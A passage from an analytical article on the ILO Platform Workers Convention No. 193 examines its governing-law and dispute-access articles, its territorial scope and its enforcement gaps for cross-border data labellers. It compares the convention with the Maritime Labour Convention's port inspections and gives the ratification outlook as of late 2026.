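Article 19 determines which country's law governs a platform worker's terms. The ILO negotiated the convention at two annual conferences. The first, in June 2025, settled little beyond definitions and scope, according to OnLabor, a labour law blog. The committee left the article on governing law in square brackets, meaning it had not agreed on the text.

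The next draft dates from August 2025, according to ITCILO, the ILO's training centre. The International Trade Union Confederation quoted the draft's wording in its comments (ITUC, 2025). Under this version, the law of the country where the work is performed "shall" govern the worker's terms, unless an international agreement provides otherwise. The unions asked the ILO to include collective agreements alongside that country's laws in this provision.

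An earlier model in *Platform Workers Convention* (De Stefano, 2025) shows what a stronger rule could have looked like. De Stefano drafted it for the ITUC and ILAW, the network of workers' lawyers, and finished it in early 2023. The ILO never negotiated over the proposal.

| | De Stefano's model, 2023 | ILO draft, August 2025 | Convention, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main rule | Law of the country where, or from where, the worker habitually works | Law of the country where the work is done | "Preferably" the law of the country where the work is done |
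| Exceptions | The worker keeps any better protection in the law of the platform's home state | International instruments and agreements between states | The same, plus national laws and regulations |
| Place of the contract | No mention | No mention | Courts and governments take it into account |

The committee's public debates don't show exactly how the last column came about. Article 19 was one of several that the employers' and workers' spokespersons negotiated in private, in the presence of the committee's chair, as De Stefano explains. Governments had fewer opportunities to put their views on record, so judges have less drafting history to consult.

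No legal obstacle prevented the delegates from keeping the August 2025 wording, and many Latin American labour codes already contain a similar rule for employees. The weaker text was a political compromise, which supports Crane and colleagues' view that some governance gaps result from governments' choices.

### Can a contract override local law?

In Labour Review's *The ILO Convention on Platform Labour*, Sangam Tripathy, who advises a federation of Indian app drivers and couriers, counts Article 19 as a loss for workers. Tripathy argues that its use of "preferably" and its reference to contractual arrangements let a platform's contract override the law of the worker's country.

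De Stefano reads the same words more favourably, treating the contract as one factor in the legal assessment and the place of work as the preferred link. Article 21 requires states to give all platform workers "easy access" to fair and effective ways of resolving disputes. De Stefano therefore argues that a clause naming a foreign law or court cannot take effect if it would keep a worker from using the rights in the convention.

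De Stefano and Tripathy have both worked for the labour side. De Stefano gave technical help to the workers' group during the negotiations and has reason to develop the strongest argument for future lawsuits. Tripathy is warning unions not to rely on the treaty. They disagree mostly about how much governments still have to do.

If Colombia ratified the convention, the student in Medellín could test both readings against Toloka's choice of Dutch law and the Amsterdam courts. The wording of Article 19 gives her some help, because it lists what can displace the law of the place of work and does not include contracts. Negotiators who wanted the contract to prevail could have added it to that list, but they wrote only that it must be taken into account.

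The exception for national laws is more dangerous to her than either phrase that Tripathy criticises. A choice-of-law clause is binding only if some country's law makes it so. Uruguay's statute lets the parties to most international contracts choose the governing law, and Brazil's 1942 rule applies the law of the country of whoever made the offer. Both are national laws that provide otherwise, so either country could ratify the convention, leave its rule unchanged and still argue that it complies with Article 19. In such a country, Tripathy's prediction would often come true.

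De Stefano's argument about the choice of court is stronger. Having to sue in Dutch, on another continent, for US$60 is hardly easy access to a remedy. The clause in the Canadian Uber case, with its US$14,500 fee, would plainly fail the same test. A platform could try to satisfy Article 21 with free online arbitration, since the article does not require a court or a hearing in the worker's country. The student would then have to show that the arbitration was unfair or ineffective.

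A choice of foreign law is less of a barrier because a Colombian judge can hear the case and apply Dutch law. The student may have to pay for evidence of what Dutch law requires, but she still gets a decision. Article 21 would help her only if that cost, or the content of Dutch law, left her without an effective remedy.

De Stefano also suggests that "preferably" allows another country's law to apply when it protects the worker better. The 2023 model had an express rule to that effect, but Article 19 does not mention which law is more favourable, so the word could equally allow a less protective one. De Stefano's suggestion fits the purpose of a labour treaty, which counts under the general rules on interpreting treaties. Those rules also allow interpreters to consult the drafting history when the meaning remains unclear, and the change from "shall" to "shall preferably" would weaken the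 worker's case.

Both authors agree that governments can do better than Article 19. The ILO's constitution treats every convention as a minimum, so a ratifying state may keep or adopt stronger rules. De Stefano suggests letting workers sue where they live or work, limiting standard contract terms that impose foreign law or foreign courts, and making the protection of platform workers an overriding mandatory rule. Colombia's constitution makes ratified labour conventions part of domestic law, so the student could cite Article 21 directly. But a judge might say that an article telling the state to "take measures" can't override a contract without a statute.

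### Remedies, enforcement and territory

Article 22 requires each ratifying state to have mechanisms for enforcing its relevant national laws and collective agreements. It does not require one state to collect records, deliver court papers or recover wages for another state. A Brazilian inspector seeking information from a company in San Francisco would therefore have no new powers.

Article 24 requires each state to apply the convention to platforms and intermediaries "operating, and digital platform workers working, in its territory". Brazil would therefore still have a duty to someone who labels data in Recife, even if the platform argued that it does not operate in Brazil because it has no office or customers there. The ILO's question-and-answer page, *How will the new convention n°193 promote decent work in the platform*, treats this duty towards workers as additional to the duty concerning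 platforms and intermediaries that operate in the state's territory.

The wording could also be read to impose a duty on a platform's home state. Toloka operates in the Netherlands, so if the Netherlands ratified, the student could argue that the Dutch government must make Toloka respect the convention for all its workers, including those in Colombia. Article 2 supports this reading because it applies the convention to "all digital platform workers" without limiting them to one country. Governments will probably resist it and apply the convention only to workers in their own territory, as the EU did in its platform directive. De Stefano's model would have settled the matter by making both home and host states responsible and requiring each to inspect and certify the conditions of workers employed from or working in its territory. Negotiators did not include such a system in the convention.

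Article 24 also leaves states discretion over subcontracting. A state that permits intermediaries must "determine and allocate" their responsibilities and the platform's. The ITUC had asked for joint liability where appropriate, so that a worker could claim the whole sum from either company. Without joint liability, a state could formally comply by making a small subcontractor solely responsible for wages, leaving workers unable to recover them if that company had no money.

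The last paragraph of Article 24 requires states to protect platforms' commercially sensitive information. This is a particular concern for data workers because of how labelling platforms already use confidentiality. De Stefano argues that the paragraph does not allow platforms to withhold information that workers, unions or inspectors need, and reports that Mexico's government made the same point during the talks. The convention does not define commercially sensitive information, so national legislators will have to define it.

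### What data workers asked for

Before the vote, Salim Wagner, Miceli and colleagues (2026) examined the draft from data workers' point of view in *Data Work in the ILO Platform Labor Convention*. They recommended that negotiators mention mental health, restrict non-disclosure agreements that stop workers from organising, and count training, waiting and preparation as paid time. They also asked for human review of rejected tasks, including who owns the output, and for work histories that workers could take from one platform to another.

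The adopted text contains none of these in full. Article 4 covers any injury to health, which should include psychological harm, though the article does not name it. The convention has no rule on waiting time or non-disclosure agreements. Article 7 encourages skills development but does not give workers a portable record. Article 15 partly addresses rejected tasks. It requires platforms to review, on request, certain automated decisions that withhold an amount due, and it requires states to ensure "appropriate human involvement".

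This would help the student only if software rejected her US$60 worth of labels. Toloka could also reply that it owed nothing, because its terms promise payment only for accepted work. De Stefano's model included a better rule, that nobody may keep work they have rejected. It would have removed the incentive to refuse good labels, regardless of her employment status or whether software or a person made the decision.

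The convention's rules on pay are weaker. Employees must receive at least the minimum wage, but governments only have to consider extending it to the self-employed. Platforms must pay all workers what the law or their contract entitles them to, on time and in full. A self-employed labeller who accepts a ten-cent task would still be owed only ten cents.

### If Brazil ratifies and the United States does not

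The worker in Recife who outlines pedestrians is in the position that most Latin American data workers would face after their own government ratified.

| Her problem | If only Brazil ratifies | If the United States ratifies too |
|---|---|---|
| No platform law covers her | Brazil must cover her, unless it excludes online work | No further change |
| The contract calls her self-employed | Brazil must make sure that facts mainly decide her status | US law must meet the same standard, at least for workers in the United States |
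| Software withholds her pay | Brazil must require the platform to review the decision | The US government might also have to require it |
| The developer set a low budget | No change | No change |
| The records are in California | No change to Brazil's powers | Still no duty to hand them to a Brazilian inspector |
| The platform ignores a Brazilian judgment | She still depends on California's recognition rules | No change |

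Ratifying the convention would mainly bind the Brazilian state. A platform would have duties only once Congress, a regulator or a court turned the convention into domestic rules, and a platform based abroad could still ignore those rules. If Brazil failed to cover people who label data at home, Brazilian unions could complain to the ILO about the state, but the ILO has no procedure for ordering a company to pay a worker.

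According to the National Law Review, the convention will affect US companies that use platform workers in countries that ratify it and put it into national law. It will certainly affect transport companies with local customers and offices. A labelling site could comply cheaply with duties such as explaining its automated decisions, and might do so to avoid trouble, but it has far less reason to accept an expensive duty that the Brazilian authorities cannot enforce.

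Ratification would still help Brazil answer charges of protectionism if it required platforms to name a local representative, because the government could present the rule as carrying out an international standard rather than as a purely domestic policy.

### The port that online work lacks

The ILO has already regulated shipping, an industry whose workers, employers and customers are spread across countries. Its Maritime Labour Convention of 2006, in force since 2013, sets minimum standards for pay, rest and living conditions at sea. The Institute for Human Rights and Business's *Will new amendments to the 2025 Maritime Labour Convention advance seafarer rights?* (2025) puts the number of seafarers at 1.9 million.

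Under the maritime convention, the country where a ship is registered, called the flag state, inspects it and, for larger ships on international voyages, issues a certificate. When the ship calls at a foreign port, officials there can check the certificate, board the ship if something looks wrong and detain it for serious breaches. Seafarers can also complain to these officials on shore. Ratifying states must treat ships from non-ratifying states no more favourably than other ships, so an owner gains little by registering in a country that has not ratified. In a joint statement reported by Cargo Insights (2026), the ILO, shipowners and unions said these controls had strengthened enforcement. All three helped create the system, and seafarers still face abandonment, unpaid wages and inspectors who miss problems.

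For years, researchers had proposed the maritime convention as a model for regulating platforms. *International Regulation of Platform Labor*, an academic proposal for an ILO treaty, cited it and warned that large platforms can escape one country's rules by moving the relevant operations elsewhere. The ILO's Global Commission also recommended the convention as a source of inspiration. De Stefano's certification system copied part of it by using a digital certificate as initial evidence that a platform had passed inspection in its home state.

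Convention No. 193 has no equivalent of the certificate or the port. Port inspections work because a ship has to enter a port to earn money, an inspector can go on board, and each day of detention costs the owner money. Labelled photographs are sent as files, which an inspector can't detain at a port, and blocking a platform's website would hurt its workers more than its owner.

Payment services could provide the inspection, since platforms have to pay their workers through them. If Brazil required these services to share the amounts with labour inspectors, the inspectors could compare payments with workers' complaints without delaying any payments. The records would not include tasks that the platform had refused to pay for, so workers would still have to report those.

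The country where the client sells its products is a better place for sanctions. If Germany used its freedom under the amended EU directive to demand proof of payment from carmakers that buy data labels, a platform in California would have to provide it or lose the order, even if the United States never ratified the convention. A rule of no more favourable treatment would prevent the carmaker from gaining by choosing an American supplier over a Dutch one. The sanction would fall first on the buyer, which Convention No. 193 does not cover.

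The certificate would be the weak point. A US agency would probably not issue one under a treaty its government opposed, so platforms would turn to private auditors, who have the conflicts of interest that LeBaron and others describe. Access to payment records would let a public authority check the auditors' work. Clients without sales in a participating country would not be covered, and a German buyer might respond by dropping workers whose payments were hard to document. A treaty would therefore need enough large markets among its members that clients would rather pay properly for the labels than leave Latin America.

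Negotiators of the maritime convention required ratification by at least 30 states that together had a third of the world's shipping tonnage before it could enter into force. Convention No. 193 needs ratification by any two states. That makes it easier for the convention to take effect early, but two countries with no major platforms or buyers could bring it into force without changing much for data workers.

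### Ratifications and unfinished work

Under Article 27, the convention takes effect twelve months after the ILO registers the second ratification, and for each later state, twelve months after that state's own ratification. No ratification appears to be on the public record as of early December 2026. Even if the ILO registered two ratifications that month, the convention would not bind any state before December 2027.

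Two bills in Argentina's lower house would approve the convention. *Ley aprobatoria del Convenio N°193 sobre el trabajo decente*, by Paulón and Farías, has only two articles. On 23 June, eleven days after the Geneva vote, Zaracho (2026) asked the chamber's president to attach the convention to a separate bill. Congressional approval would only authorise the president to ratify, and the current government abstained in Geneva. Unions are campaigning elsewhere too. In September a delegation pressed the labour minister of Mauritius to ratify, according to *Mauritius*, a report by BWI, an international federation of building workers' unions.

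The United States has often declined to ratify ILO conventions, and Littler thinks it is unlikely to ratify this one. European governments ratify them more often, so the Netherlands, Toloka's home state, is a more realistic target for campaigners.

The ILO still has to finish the Recommendation, which would give non-binding guidance on applying the convention. Negotiators ran out of time to discuss it, and it should return to the conference within two or three years, according to Tripathy. The National Law Review wrongly reported that delegates had adopted it. The 2025 draft encouraged collective bargaining across borders where appropriate. The ITUC wants the Recommendation to tell governments to consider shifting the burden of proof to platforms, including in disputes over employment status. That could help the student in Medellín, who cannot keep copies of her tasks.

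Before the vote, Bot Populi's *From Recognition to Responsibility* (2026) argued that the draft relied on national jurisdiction and a workplace with clear boundaries, while platforms control work through software and chains of intermediaries that cross borders. Delegates acknowledged part of this problem in the preamble, which notes that clients, workers and platforms may be in different countries. They also adopted a resolution with the convention that describes cooperation between member states as particularly relevant, according to the ILO's question-and-answer page. The resolution is not binding and does not give an inspector in Recife a right to records in California. Governments that want such a right will have to negotiate it with each other.
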